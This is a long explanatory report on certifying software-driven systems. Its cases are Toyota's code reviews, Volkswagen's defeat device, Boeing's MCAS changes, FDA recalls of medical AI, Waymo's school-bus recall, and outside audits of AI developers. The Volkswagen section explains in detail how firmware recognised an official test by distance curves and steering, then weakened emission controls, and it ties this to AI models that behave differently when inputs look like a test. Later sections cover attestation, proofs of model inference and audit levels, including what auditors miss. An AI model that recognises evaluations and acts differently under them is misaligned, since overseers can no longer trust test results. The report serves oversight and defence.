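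### Checking the reviewers

Reviewing code in a secure room protects the maker's secrets but makes the reviewers' conclusions hard to check. NASA wrote that the lowest-priority task in the Camry's software resets the watchdog, so the computer restarts if that task stops running. Barr told the jury that a routine triggered by the clock resets the watchdog, which would make it a much weaker safeguard. Anyone with the code could probably find out who is right, but the code is still confidential, and Barr's report of over 800 pages never became public. By contrast, the publication of FST's code let other researchers measure the effect of a function that the first reviewers could only describe.

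Secrecy is a bigger problem when reviewers find no flaws than when they find one. A reported flaw is usually specific enough to test. California's attackers could test a weakness on a real machine, and Matthews and colleagues could switch off one function. A clean result can't be tested this way, so its value depends on how long the reviewers had, which tools they used and what they did not see. A certifier who reports no defects should therefore list the code that was missing and the facts that came only from the maker. Even a complete list would not rule out deliberate concealment like Volkswagen's.

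Blaze concluded from the California review that no review will find every bug, so a secure system needs a design that can tolerate the ones that remain. Both Toyota reviews describe a defence of this sort. NASA noted that a brake that overrides the throttle protects the driver against electronic, software and mechanical failures. Barr argued that the monitor chip could have restarted the main processor whenever the driver was braking and the throttle was not closing, at no extra cost per car. A reviewer can check whether a car has such a defence, and whether it runs separately from the software it guards against, without finding the bugs themselves.

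## When the running system differs from the certified one

Reviewing a system's code and test records is useful only if the system people use behaves like the one the certifier examined. New York's laboratory rewrote its DNA program after validation, so the program in use was no longer the one that had been validated. Volkswagen's diesel cars and Boeing's 737 MAX are better-known cases. Volkswagen's cars ran the same software on the road as in the official test, but the company had designed it to behave differently during a test. Boeing gave a flight-control function more power after the early safety assessments, and key people at the regulator did not know. Most technical remedies can detect changed software but not software that recognises a test.

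### How road tests exposed Volkswagen

Regulators traditionally measured a car's exhaust on a dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets the wheels turn while the car stays in place. The driver follows a published pattern of speeds, which in the main American test lasts 31 minutes and covers 11 miles. Publishing the pattern makes the test fair and repeatable, but it also lets the maker know exactly how the car will be driven.

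The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research non-profit, paid West Virginia University about $69,000 to measure the exhaust of European diesel cars on American roads (Carder, Besch and colleagues, 2016). *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) describes how the team drove three cars over five routes in California with portable measuring equipment. Two of the cars also went through the official test at the California regulator's laboratory. The limit for nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and help form smog, was about 0.043 grams per kilometre.

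| Car | Laboratory test | On the road |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.022 g/km | 15 to 35 times the limit |
| B | 0.016 g/km | 5 to 20 times the limit |
| C | Not part of the laboratory test | At or below the limit, except about 10 times the limit on hilly rural roads |

The high emissions on the road had no obvious innocent explanation. The researchers had scanned the cars' computers for faults and found none. They also started the road tests with warm engines, which normally pollute less than cold ones, whereas the laboratory test includes a cold start. Car B's emissions averaged six times the limit on a trip of nearly 4,000 kilometres between California and Washington State, although they stayed below the limit on some flat stretches with cruise control on.

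Thompson and colleagues accused nobody, did not name the makers in their summary, and cautioned that the results applied only to these three cars. WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) later identified the two high-emitting cars as Volkswagens.

Regulators waited another 16 months for an explanation. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled cars for a software update, which did not solve the problem. According to DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*, the company admitted in September 2015 that its cars had a second set of engine settings meant to run only during certification tests. By then the regulators had made clear they would not approve its 2016 diesel models without an explanation. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* reports emissions of up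 to 40 times the limit in normal driving.

### How the software recognised a test

Contag, Li and colleagues published the details in 2017 in *How They Did It*. They analysed the engine computer's firmware (its installed software), obtaining copies from Volkswagen's portal for repair shops and from enthusiasts who modify cars. Bosch made the computer and wrote the code, and Volkswagen adjusted the code's behaviour by setting stored constants.

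Bosch's documentation calls the part that recognises a test the "customer-specific acoustic condition". If the engine starts at ordinary temperatures and air pressure, the software begins in the clean mode needed to pass a test. It then tracks time and distance. Each stored pair of curves gives the shortest and longest distance a car could have covered at each moment of a particular official test. Once the distance driven has fallen outside every pair, the software switches to its road settings, which can, for example, change how much exhaust gas goes back into the engine. Sending back less raises nitrogen oxide emissions.

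Suppose a driver joins a motorway two minutes after starting. Ten minutes into the journey, the car might have covered nine miles, compared with about four in the main American test. Its driving also no longer matches the faster tests, because it was too slow at the start. The software therefore switches modes.

It did Volkswagen little harm if the software stayed in clean mode on a real road, because the car only polluted less than it might have. Switching to the road settings during a test could have exposed the company. Some later curves were loose enough to fit ten different official tests, so the software also checked the steering. Turning the wheel more than 20 degrees for over a second ruled out a test, because a car on test rollers doesn't need to be steered. Contag and colleagues found this check in four versions, apparently dated 3 December 2014, when California's regulator was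 already investigating.

The basic trick was older. Contag and colleagues mention Cadillacs from 1991 to 1995 that used a richer fuel mixture whenever the air conditioning was on, although official tests took place with it off. General Motors paid an $11 million fine.

Contag and colleagues also wrote a program that searches firmware for comparisons with such curves. It finished analysing 924 versions, averaging less than two minutes each, and found the test-recognising function in 406 (44%).

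### Would disclosure have exposed it sooner?

A certifier with full access could have found the function. Bosch's documentation for one version diagrams the logic on page 3,102 of 8,771. Anyone who plotted the curves beside the published tests would have seen the match. But a reviewer would first have had to question a function labelled as acoustic, among thousands of unrelated pages. Contag and colleagues already knew that the cars cheated, and other researchers had published some of the details.

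To tell whether a car cheated, a certifier would have needed the stored constants as well as the source code. The code compares distances with curves, but the constants determine whether those curves match an official test. In 73 of the 406 versions, the constants disabled every comparison. The same code could therefore be harmless in one car and enable cheating in another, much as a neural network's code can do different things with different weights.

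American law already required a weaker kind of disclosure. ICCT (2016) explains that carmakers had to list every device that alters a car's emission controls, justify it, and state which measurements it responds to. Volkswagen had not declared the software that recognized emissions tests. Supplying false source code is riskier than leaving an item off a list, provided the certifier can check that the code matches the software in the car.

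Even full disclosure would not settle every argument about what the law allows. Makers can legally reduce emission controls for some purposes, such as protecting the engine from damage. After the scandal, the British, French and German governments tested almost 150 diesel models on the road. About 90% exceeded the limit they had met in the laboratory, according to the University of Michigan, and average emissions were more than six times the limit. These makers claimed that their devices, which they had not hidden, were exempt. Reading the code could show when the controls weakened, but someone would still have to judge whether the engine needed the protection.

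Disclosing the code and constants would probably have exposed Volkswagen sooner if a reviewer had been looking for code that recognized the test. However, road measurements were cheaper and did not require the company's cooperation or a theory about how it was cheating. They are also harder to evade. The Fiat 500X used a different device, a timer that weakened the emission controls after about the length of a test. The search program written by Contag and colleagues could not find it, but a longer drive would.

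Regulators have since changed their tests. Fleet Maintenance's *EPA sends Notice of Violation of the Clean Air Act to Volkswagen* reports that the EPA told all carmakers it would add tests to look for defeat devices, the legal term for such mechanisms. The European Union added road tests to its approval process in 2017. ICCT's *VW defeat devices* describes a seven-step method for finding suspicious changes in emissions by testing the vehicle, without access to its code. Such tests work best if the maker cannot predict them, and the same applies to tests of AI models that behave differently when their inputs look like a test.

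### How Boeing's MCAS changed

The Boeing 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and they change how it handles in some conditions. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a sensor indicates that the nose is too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS pushes the nose down by moving the stabilizer, the horizontal surface at the tail.

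Boeing first designed MCAS to act only at high speed in unusual manoeuvres, and to move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, after test pilots found that the aircraft handled badly near a stall at low speed, Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds and raised the maximum to 2.5 degrees.

*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, reports that two senior managers approved the MCAS redesign on the morning of 30 March. About three hours later, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked an FAA official for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The official, who did not know about the redesign, agreed. The committee could not determine whether the chief technical pilot knew about it.

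*Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), the Joint Authorities Technical Review's report by specialists from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, shows why the new limit mattered. Boeing assumed that pilots would respond to a mistaken activation within four seconds. At 0.27 degrees per second, the stabilizer would move about 1.1 degrees in that time, which Boeing expected pilots could overcome. The old limit would have stopped it at 0.6 degrees however slowly they reacted, but under the new one it could keep moving for more than nine seconds.

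In a simulator in 2012, one of Boeing's test pilots took over ten seconds to respond to an MCAS activation and found the result "catastrophic". Boeing never told the FAA, because no rule specifically required it to. MCAS also relied on one sensor at a time and could activate repeatedly. On a Lion Air flight in October 2018, a faulty reading set it off more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed. An Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in similar circumstances in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people.

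The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing did not update some certification documents as MCAS changed, or consistently update its safety assessments. The FAA received information about MCAS in fragments, through groups that were not in contact with each other. The reviewers thought that FAA specialists with the full details would probably have demanded further analysis, which would probably have shown that the stabilizer could overpower the pilots' main control for raising the nose.

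Boeing replied that it had repeatedly told the FAA about the wider operating range, and that FAA staff had observed the redesigned MCAS in test flights. The committee accepted that some communications had mentioned the change. The Department of Transportation's inspector general concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process, but that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash.

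The aircraft that crashed were running the redesigned MCAS, which the FAA had certified, although parts of the record still described the milder version. Checking that each aircraft carried the certified software would therefore have found nothing wrong.

### When the maker certifies its own work

The FAA relies heavily on manufacturers' employees to carry out certification tasks on its behalf. By November 2016, it had delegated 79 of the 737 MAX's 91 certification plans to Boeing. It initially kept the right to approve two safety assessments that covered MCAS, but delegated both approvals to Boeing's certification unit in December 2016 and January 2017. It certified the aircraft in March 2017.

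Delegation gives a regulator access to engineers who know the product far better than the regulator's own staff could. Most aviation authorities use it, and the Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that extensive delegation does not in itself compromise safety if the regulator stays closely involved. The FAA did not know enough about MCAS to judge Boeing's work on it independently. The reviewers also heard reports of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who represented the FAA.

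In 2013, Boeing staff worried that presenting MCAS as new might bring "greater certification and training impact", so they planned to describe it outside the company as an addition to an existing system. A Boeing employee who represented the FAA approved the plan, which shows the conflict of interest in that role. But such employees can also notice real problems. In 2015, one asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to a single faulty sensor, the weakness behind both crashes. The question stayed inside Boeing, and the design did not change.

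The FAA says it has never allowed companies to police themselves, and that delegation extends its own expertise under strict oversight. The inspector general found that Boeing's arrangements did not ensure that employees doing delegated work were independent enough. A law passed in December 2020 requires makers of airliners to give the FAA information about safety-critical systems, including significant changes to them. This directly addresses the MCAS failure, although the maker still has to recognise which changes are significant.

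The FAA still delegates some certification to Boeing, and announced that from 20 July 2026 the company could again certify every new 737 MAX and 787 as safe to operate when it leaves the factory (FAA, 2026). For months the agency and Boeing had issued these certificates in alternate weeks, and the FAA found comparable production quality in both sets of weeks. This is useful evidence about inspections of finished aircraft, although Boeing's staff knew that the FAA was comparing the results. It offers little reassurance about design approval, where a regulator may not know which question to ask.

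### Fingerprints of approved software

A certifier can identify a version of a program by its hash, a short string of characters calculated from the whole file. One common method, SHA-256, gives 64 characters for a file of any size. Changing a single bit of the file produces a very different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash.

Gambling regulators routinely use hashes. A laboratory tests a slot machine's software, and the regulator records the hash of the approved version. An inspector can later calculate the hash of the software in a machine on the casino floor and compare the two. But the inspector has to trust the checking equipment. In the early 1990s, Ronald Harris, a programmer at Nevada's gambling regulator, rigged slot machines to pay out when a player inserted coins in a particular pattern. He reportedly did it by tampering with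 the inspectors' checking equipment.

A regulator could also require every safety assessment to include the hash of the software version it describes, or of the requirements document if the software does not exist yet. The hashes in the assessments of the milder MCAS would not have matched the version that Boeing wanted to certify. A clerk with no knowledge of aerodynamics could have noticed the mismatch and asked for a new assessment. The mismatch would not have shown that the change was dangerous, because correcting a spelling mistake in a cockpit message changes the hash just as completely.

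Checking software hashes would not have exposed Volkswagen's emissions cheating, because the cars ran the same file on the test rollers and on the road. That file contained both modes and the curves for choosing between them, so its hash would always have matched.

### From source code to the running machine

A hash normally identifies the compiled file that a machine runs, while reviewers read the source code. Reproducible builds can connect the two. Compiling the same source twice often gives slightly different files because the tools insert details such as the time or a folder name. Once the developers have removed these differences, a certifier can compile the disclosed source and check that the resulting file has the same hash as the product's. If Volkswagen had given regulators a version of its code without the cheating function, this check would have exposed the substitution. If it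 had supplied the real code, the check would have confirmed that the cars ran it, but a reviewer would still have had to notice the curves that the software used to recognize an emissions test.

A certifier can hash a trained network's finished weights, but usually can't confirm by retraining the network that they came from the disclosed data. Repeating a large training run rarely gives identical weights, partly because processors working in parallel add numbers in a varying order and round the results differently.

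Attestation lets a certifier check a machine from a distance. As the machine starts, a secure chip records the hash of each program before it runs, combining it with what it has recorded so far:

new record = hash(old record, hash of next program)

The final record depends on every program and the order in which they started. The chip uses a secret key to sign both the record and a random number that the certifier has just sent, so the operator can't replay an old answer. Apple uses this kind of system for the servers that handle some AI requests from its devices. It publishes the hashes of its server software, and a device sends a request only to servers that can attest that they are running a published version.

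With attestation, an authority could check a fleet of driverless cars every night and find any that had missed an update or received an unapproved one. But a standard startup record does not show whether someone tampered with a program after it started. The check also depends on the hardware being secure. In October 2025, researchers described an attack called TEE.fail, in which someone with physical access to a server could use equipment costing under $1,000 to extract secret keys and forge attestations. This matters most when the certifier distrusts the operator, who has the machine in its own building.

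### Proving which model gave an answer

With a zero-knowledge proof, the certifier can check mathematically that an answer came from the certified model, without trusting the hardware. The maker first publishes a commitment, as in the scheme that Kroll and colleagues proposed for official decisions, but here the commitment is to the model's weights. For each answer, the operator then supplies a proof that the committed model produces this output from this input. The operator's computer makes the proof by turning every step of the calculation into equations and using randomly chosen checks to show that they all hold. A false claim has a negligible chance of passing. The certifier can check the proof quickly without seeing the weights.

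Producing the proof is slow. In *zkGPT* (2025), Wenjie Qu and colleagues reported proving a run of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, in under 25 seconds, over 100 times faster than earlier methods. *zkPyTorch* (2025), from the company Polyhedra, reported about 150 seconds per token for a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, on a single processor core. At that speed, proving a 400-token answer would take nearly 17 hours. More processors would help, but the leading models are much larger, so proving every answer of a popular chatbot is unrealistic at these speeds.

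An operator could prove a sample of answers instead. It would first commit to a record of all its answers, and an auditor would then choose some at random. If the operator had used a cheaper model for 1% of all its answers, a sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of these, and the operator could not produce a valid proof for it.

Proofs that the committed software correctly computed an output are a strong defence against a secretly substituted model. They would not have exposed Volkswagen's cheating, because they would only have confirmed that the committed software correctly calculated the high-emission settings from the car's speed and steering. They also can't establish that an input is genuine, so a proof about a driverless car's decision would not show whether mud was covering the camera.

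### Approving changes in advance

These methods detect changes, but many changes are improvements. If every update needs a new certificate, a maker may leave a known fault in place to avoid the delay. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, therefore lets makers submit a predetermined change control plan. Congress authorised these plans in December 2022, and the FDA published its final guidance on their use for AI in December 2024.

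A plan describes the intended changes, explains how the maker will develop and test each one, and includes an assessment of their benefits and risks. The FDA reviews the plan with the device. The maker can then make the changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan.

For example, the maker of a program that finds strokes in brain scans might plan to retrain it for new scanner models. The plan could require that the new version still find at least 92% of the strokes in a reserved set of scans. If the retrained program finds 90%, the maker can't release it under the plan. Extending the program to children would need a new review if the plan covered only adults.

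A similar plan for MCAS might have allowed adjustments up to the original 0.6 degrees. Raising the limit to 2.5 degrees would then have triggered a new review without anyone having to decide whether the change was significant. The plan would still have relied on Boeing to report the change. Also, software that can detect the agreed test can pass it after every update and still behave differently in use.

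### Records made in use

Event logs record what a system did, so they can help with both kinds of failure. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, and makers and users must usually keep the logs they control for at least six months. The football stadium's face-recognition system would have to record when it was in use, which database it searched, which images led to a match and who checked the results.

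An operator can make a system's log hard to rewrite by including in each entry the hash of the entry before it. Altering an old entry then changes every later hash, so an outsider who regularly receives the latest hash from the operator can detect the alteration. The system can still record something false. A log of Volkswagen's emission controls in daily driving would have shown them weakening outside the test conditions, unless Volkswagen had also written the logging software to conceal it.

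Someone also has to read the logs in time. The day before the Lion Air crash, a sensor on the same aircraft gave faulty readings, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down until the crew switched off the motor that moved the stabilizer. The flight recorder stored all of this, but investigators read it only after the next flight crashed.

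## Faults found after approval in medical AI and driverless cars

Once a system is in use, its recalls, accidents and traffic fines provide evidence that no certifier could have had beforehand. In the United States, such records exist for both medical AI and driverless cars. The FDA reviews most medical AI before hospitals can buy it, but no federal agency has to approve a driverless car's software.

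### What the FDA sees before clearance

Most AI-enabled medical devices reach the American market through the 510(k) route. The maker must show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale, known as the predicate. It submits a comparison with the predicate, a description of the software, a risk analysis, test results and a list of known faults. The maker of a program that marks possible bleeding on brain scans, for example, might run it on 300 old scans that radiologists have diagnosed and report how many bleeds it found. The submission does not normally include source code or a model's weights, and the FDA does not generally require a trial on new patients.

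The FDA can judge from such a file how the program performed on those 300 scans. It learns much less about how the program will perform in a hospital with a different scanner, or about whether radiologists will look less carefully at a scan once the program has found nothing.

*1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (2026) points out that gaps in evidence can pass down a chain of predicates, because a new device may be equivalent to an older one that also lacked rigorous clinical testing. A novel device can instead take the De Novo route, in which the maker must demonstrate safety and effectiveness independently.

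### Recalls of AI-enabled devices

An FDA recall can be a correction, such as a software fix, or a removal from the market. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, looked up 950 cleared devices in the FDA's recall database in November 2024 and found 182 recalls involving 60 of the devices (6.3%). Errors in diagnosis or measurement accounted for 109 recalls, and delays or loss of function for another 44.

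Of the 182 recalls, 79 (43.4%) came within a year of clearance, about double the rate reported for all 510(k) devices. But the recalled devices averaged three recalls each, and only 3.4% of all the devices had a recall in their first year.

Lee and colleagues found that devices with no clinical validation in the FDA's public summaries had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, after adjusting for company type, year of clearance and medical specialty. For example, if 4% of validated devices were recalled, about 10% of the others would be.

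This doesn't prove that missing validation causes recalls. Some makers may have run studies that the summaries omit. A maker may also recall a scanner with built-in AI for an electrical fault that no clinical study of the AI would have found. Publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the odds of a recall. Investors may push them to launch too early, as Lee and colleagues suggest, but their devices may also be in more hospitals, where more people can notice a fault. A spokesperson for the US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it "is not able to confirm" the study's numbers.

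A newer study, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), found a weaker link. It followed 903 devices until August 2024, by which time 43 had been recalled.

| Group | Devices | With a recall |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical study reported | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| No clinical study | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| No information about a study | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |
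| Software only | 664 | 14 (2.1%) |
| Software combined with hardware | 239 | 29 (12.1%) |

In these raw figures, devices without a clinical study had three times the recall rate of devices with one. But hardware made a bigger difference, and Lee and colleagues had not adjusted for it. After Ren and colleagues adjusted for hardware and many other factors, devices with no information about a study had a recall rate 1.39 times that of devices with a reported study. The plausible range was 0.84 to 3.52, so the data are compatible with either no link or a strong one.

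They may have adjusted for too much, however, because they included the kinds of problem that people reported after a device went on sale. If poor testing leads to such problems, and the problems lead to recalls, this adjustment would hide part of the effect of poor testing. A certifier should probably still ask for a clinical study, but neither paper establishes how many recalls one would prevent.

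Of the 43 recalled devices, 12 had problems with how people used them, the most common kind of problem reported. A certifier can't find most such problems in the code. User reports are also patchy. Ren and colleagues searched the FDA's database of problem reports and the safety notices of 18 European countries, and found nothing on 826 of the 903 devices. Yet 22 of those 826 were recalled, more than half of all the recalled devices. When a program and a radiologist both miss a tumour, people may take the error for an ordinary human mistake and not report the software.

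### Permits, self-certification and the UN rules

American carmakers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, but those standards do not cover how an automated system should drive. States fill part of the gap. California requires permits for driverless testing and for carrying passengers, while Texas had no permit requirement when Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company, began its service in Austin. The SELF DRIVE Act, introduced in Congress in February 2026, would clarify and expand the powers of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) over automated vehicles.

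In most of Europe and in Japan, an authority has to approve a type of vehicle before anyone can sell it. A United Nations forum on vehicle rules voted on 24 June 2026 to extend this system to fully automated driving. The regulation has four main parts, which the law firm Sidley described from the January draft in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026):

- The maker must run a safety management system covering the vehicle's whole life, with regular internal and external audits.
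- It must test the driving system in simulation, on a track and on real roads, and show that its simulations are credible.
- It must submit a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is free of unreasonable risk under the conditions it is designed for.
- After sale, it must monitor the vehicles, investigate safety-related events and report them to the authorities.

The authority can ask for demonstrations, audits or further tests, but the rules set few measurable thresholds. One rule states that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision", without giving an acceptable rate. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), which collects the forum's documents, China is preparing a more detailed national regulation based on the UN text.

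The forum adopted the same requirements under two international agreements. Under the 1958 agreement, countries accept each other's approvals without further checks, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. A lax authority in one country could therefore let a poorly examined car into many others. The United States, China and Canada voted for the rules under a 1998 agreement, which doesn't require countries to accept each other's approvals and lets each country decide whether to put the rules into its own law. Sidley thinks the United States almost certainly won't do so.

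The regulation is not yet in force. A notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them object, it will take effect at the end of January 2027.

### How a safety case is built

A safety case starts with a claim. The argument breaks the claim down into smaller claims and explains why they add up to the first one, and each of the smaller claims then needs evidence. Take the claim that a driverless car stays stopped for a school bus until the bus has switched off its red lights and folded away its stop arm. An invented safety case for it might look like this:

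| Supporting claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The car recognises school buses and their signals | Detection rates on labelled recordings, by weather, light and angle |
| It stops for the signals and stays stopped | Track tests and simulations of many kinds of encounter |
| No other driving rule makes it move off early | Analysis of which rule takes priority, with tests in which rules conflict |
| Staff who answer the car's requests for help answer correctly | Error rates of staff on recorded scenes |
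| New software releases preserve all of this | The same tests before each release, and records of encounters afterwards |

A reviewer can notice a missing claim more easily in a list like this than in thousands of pages of test results. If the third row were absent, a careful reader might ask what else could make the car move. The argument also has to cover more than the design. *Safety assurance argument context for automated driving* (2024), by MISRA, a group that writes guidelines for the car industry, includes manufacturing, operation, maintenance and disposal.

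A safety case can also mislead, since the people who write it usually set out to show that a product is safe. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. An official review found that the people who prepared the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, partly because they assumed that an aircraft with a long service record was safe anyway.

### Waymo's cars and the school buses

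In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly stopped or slowed for school buses and then drove past them while the buses' lights were still flashing. Waymo explains the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software included a rule against holding up priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses. A release dated 20 August, which most of the fleet received in mid-September, changed how the software predicted other road users' actions. After that, the software sometimes classified a car that had stopped for a school bus as being in the bus's way, and the car moved off.

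Waymo dates the first known case to 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then carried on, and says it found the case through its own monitoring. On the same day in Atlanta, a car stopped at a side street, then drove around the front of a bus, close to children getting off, and along its other side. NHTSA learned of the Atlanta incident from a media report and opened an investigation on 17 October, according to its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025).

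Waymo's engineers found the fault in October while investigating a rise in incidents in which its driverless cars failed to stay stopped for school buses. Between 5 and 17 November, the company installed a fix on all 3,067 affected vehicles so that staying stopped took priority over getting out of the bus's way. It filed the recall on 10 December and reported 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

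Much of the outside evidence came from cameras on the school buses. Austin's school district had documented 19 violations by late November and asked Waymo to stop driving while children were travelling to and from school. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), an NHTSA official asked the company whether it would comply and whether it planned a recall. According to Government Technology, the district's lawyer wrote that five of the violations came after Waymo said in a letter of 5 November that updates were in place. Some of those cars may not yet have had the fix, because Waymo did not finish installing it until 17 November.

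But the violations continued. Ekbatani (2026) reported in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* that the district had counted 24 by mid-January, even though Waymo had tested its software on the district's buses in December. Education Week (2026) reported that Atlanta's schools had recorded nine since May 2025. If any of those nine happened before the August release, the fault that Waymo corrected was not the only cause.

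One of the January violations had a different cause. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the federal accident investigators, a Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus on 12 January. It then sent a remote assistant the question, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms.

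In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the recall had fixed the problem. Most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished installing the fix (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). Waymo replied that it had received no school-bus citation since March (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, 2026). Violations may still have occurred, because a citation requires somebody to record the violation and the police to act on it.

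### Whether a reviewer could have foreseen it

A reviewer with a list of the software's driving rules could have spotted that the rule to stay stopped for a school bus conflicted with the rule not to block one. The obvious question was which rule took priority, and a good safety case would have included the answer.

However, a reviewer who sees that two rules might conflict does not yet know that they will. The rule against blocking priority vehicles was in earlier releases too, and by Waymo's account it caused no such trouble until August. Anyone who had examined one of those releases could have seen both rules work properly in every test. The change that made them conflict was in the part of the software that predicts movement, which in driverless cars is usually a trained network. A reviewer who compared the old and new weights would therefore have had little chance of seeing what the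 change would do at a school bus.

Ordinary test driving would probably have missed the fault as well. Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles a week, and the 12 citations fell within seven weeks, or about one per 1.2 million miles. A test drive of 100,000 miles would have had less than a one-in-ten chance of producing a citation. The practical way to catch the fault was to replay recorded encounters with stopped school buses through the new release and count how often the car moved off early. A reviewer could have checked whether Waymo's release tests included this replay, and that information might have been the most useful thing to disclose.

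The remote assistant's mistake was harder to predict from documents. A reviewer could have learned from a description of the procedure that one wrong answer could send a car past a bus, but would have needed tests of the staff to learn how often they answer wrongly. The first version of the UN rules does not address remote assistance (GlobalAutoRegs). In October 2026 the European Commission proposed amendments that would divide responsibilities more clearly between makers and operators and require a recovery plan for fleet-wide failures (GlobalAutoRegs).

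Waymo has since had to recall its software for other faults. One recall notice says cars could slow down and then drive into standing water on faster roads (NHTSA, 2026). In June 2026 the company recalled its software again because cars could enter closed construction zones on freeways. Waymo said one cause was that the software had wrongly prioritized avoiding other freeway hazards (NHTSA, 2026). As with the school buses, one sensible rule had overridden another. Waymo responded to both faults by restricting where or when its cars could drive until it had a permanent fix, and a certifier could require the same.

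### What the crash rates leave out

Waymo says its cars have twelve times fewer crashes that injure pedestrians than human drivers do (Bloomberg Government, *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents*, 2025). This matches a 2025 paper by the company's own researchers, which covered 56.7 million driverless miles and found 92% fewer such crashes than expected from human drivers in the same cities.

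The insurer Swiss Re worked with Waymo on another comparison, based on insurance claims. Waymo's cars had two injury claims over 25.3 million miles, while Swiss Re would expect about 26 from human drivers over the same distance. An insurer has good data on human drivers and a financial reason to estimate risk correctly, but a joint study with Waymo is not fully independent. Outsiders can check part of the comparison because NHTSA requires companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles, but the mileage figures come largely from Waymo. NHTSA is renewing the reporting requirement in a reduced form (NHTSA, 2026).

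Differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance, and they are the best evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people than human drivers do. They are weaker evidence about deaths, because the 100 million miles Waymo had driven by July 2025 fell well short of the 275 million that Kalra and Paddock calculated were needed. A fair comparison is also difficult because Waymo decides where its cars operate and can keep them off flooded roads, while people often drive in bad weather. Researchers can match cities and road types, but matching every condition is much harder.

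The school-bus violations in the recall would not have appeared in these crash rates, because none led to a collision. Every car running the same release may share such a fault, however good the fleet's average is. When the August release reached most of the fleet, Waymo's published figures were based on miles driven with older software.

Waymo also said that its November update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo to file voluntary software recall regarding self-driving cars*. That is a low standard. On 12 January, five other vehicles passed the same bus as the Waymo car. Testing the company's claim would require counting how often Waymo cars and human drivers each meet a stopped school bus and how often they fail to stay stopped. Stop-arm cameras like those on the Austin bus could supply the second number, but they record only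 the vehicles that fail to stop, so the first would have to come from Waymo's logs and a separate traffic survey.

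## Outside reviews of the leading AI developers

In Europe and the United States, no independent body certifies the general-purpose models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Developers instead invite government institutes, non-profits, consultancies and other outsiders to examine their models, usually on terms they negotiate with each one.

For example, METR, a non-profit that tests leading AI models, reviewed Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5.1. METR could query the model for ten business days before its release and read the model's written reasoning. But METR (2026) based its assessment mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR worked unpaid and drafted the summary, which Anthropic could edit before METR approved the final version.

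*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that at the end of 2025 most outside evaluators had only the access that any user has. Developers often updated a system without letting anyone reassess it, and the documents they published with a new model sometimes didn't name the evaluators.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, because an auditor can assess one model correctly and still misjudge the danger. A developer's public chatbot may be well controlled while its staff use a version with wider permissions and fewer filters. The public service's filters also don't help if a thief copies the weights and runs the model without them.

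They propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how far outsiders can rely on an audit:

| Level | Length | Access | Example of a conclusion | What the auditor could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model, some with filters off; selected documents; key staff | Three weeks of tests found no evidence that the system reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack | Differences between documents and practice; anything concealed |
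| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some access to internals; safety cases; records of decisions, incidents and computing; staff in many roles | The company's own tests gave the same results when repeated, and it followed its release procedure | Problems in areas not sampled; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models and training data; continuous monitoring; authority to examine anything | The company has hidden no training run above an agreed size | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion |
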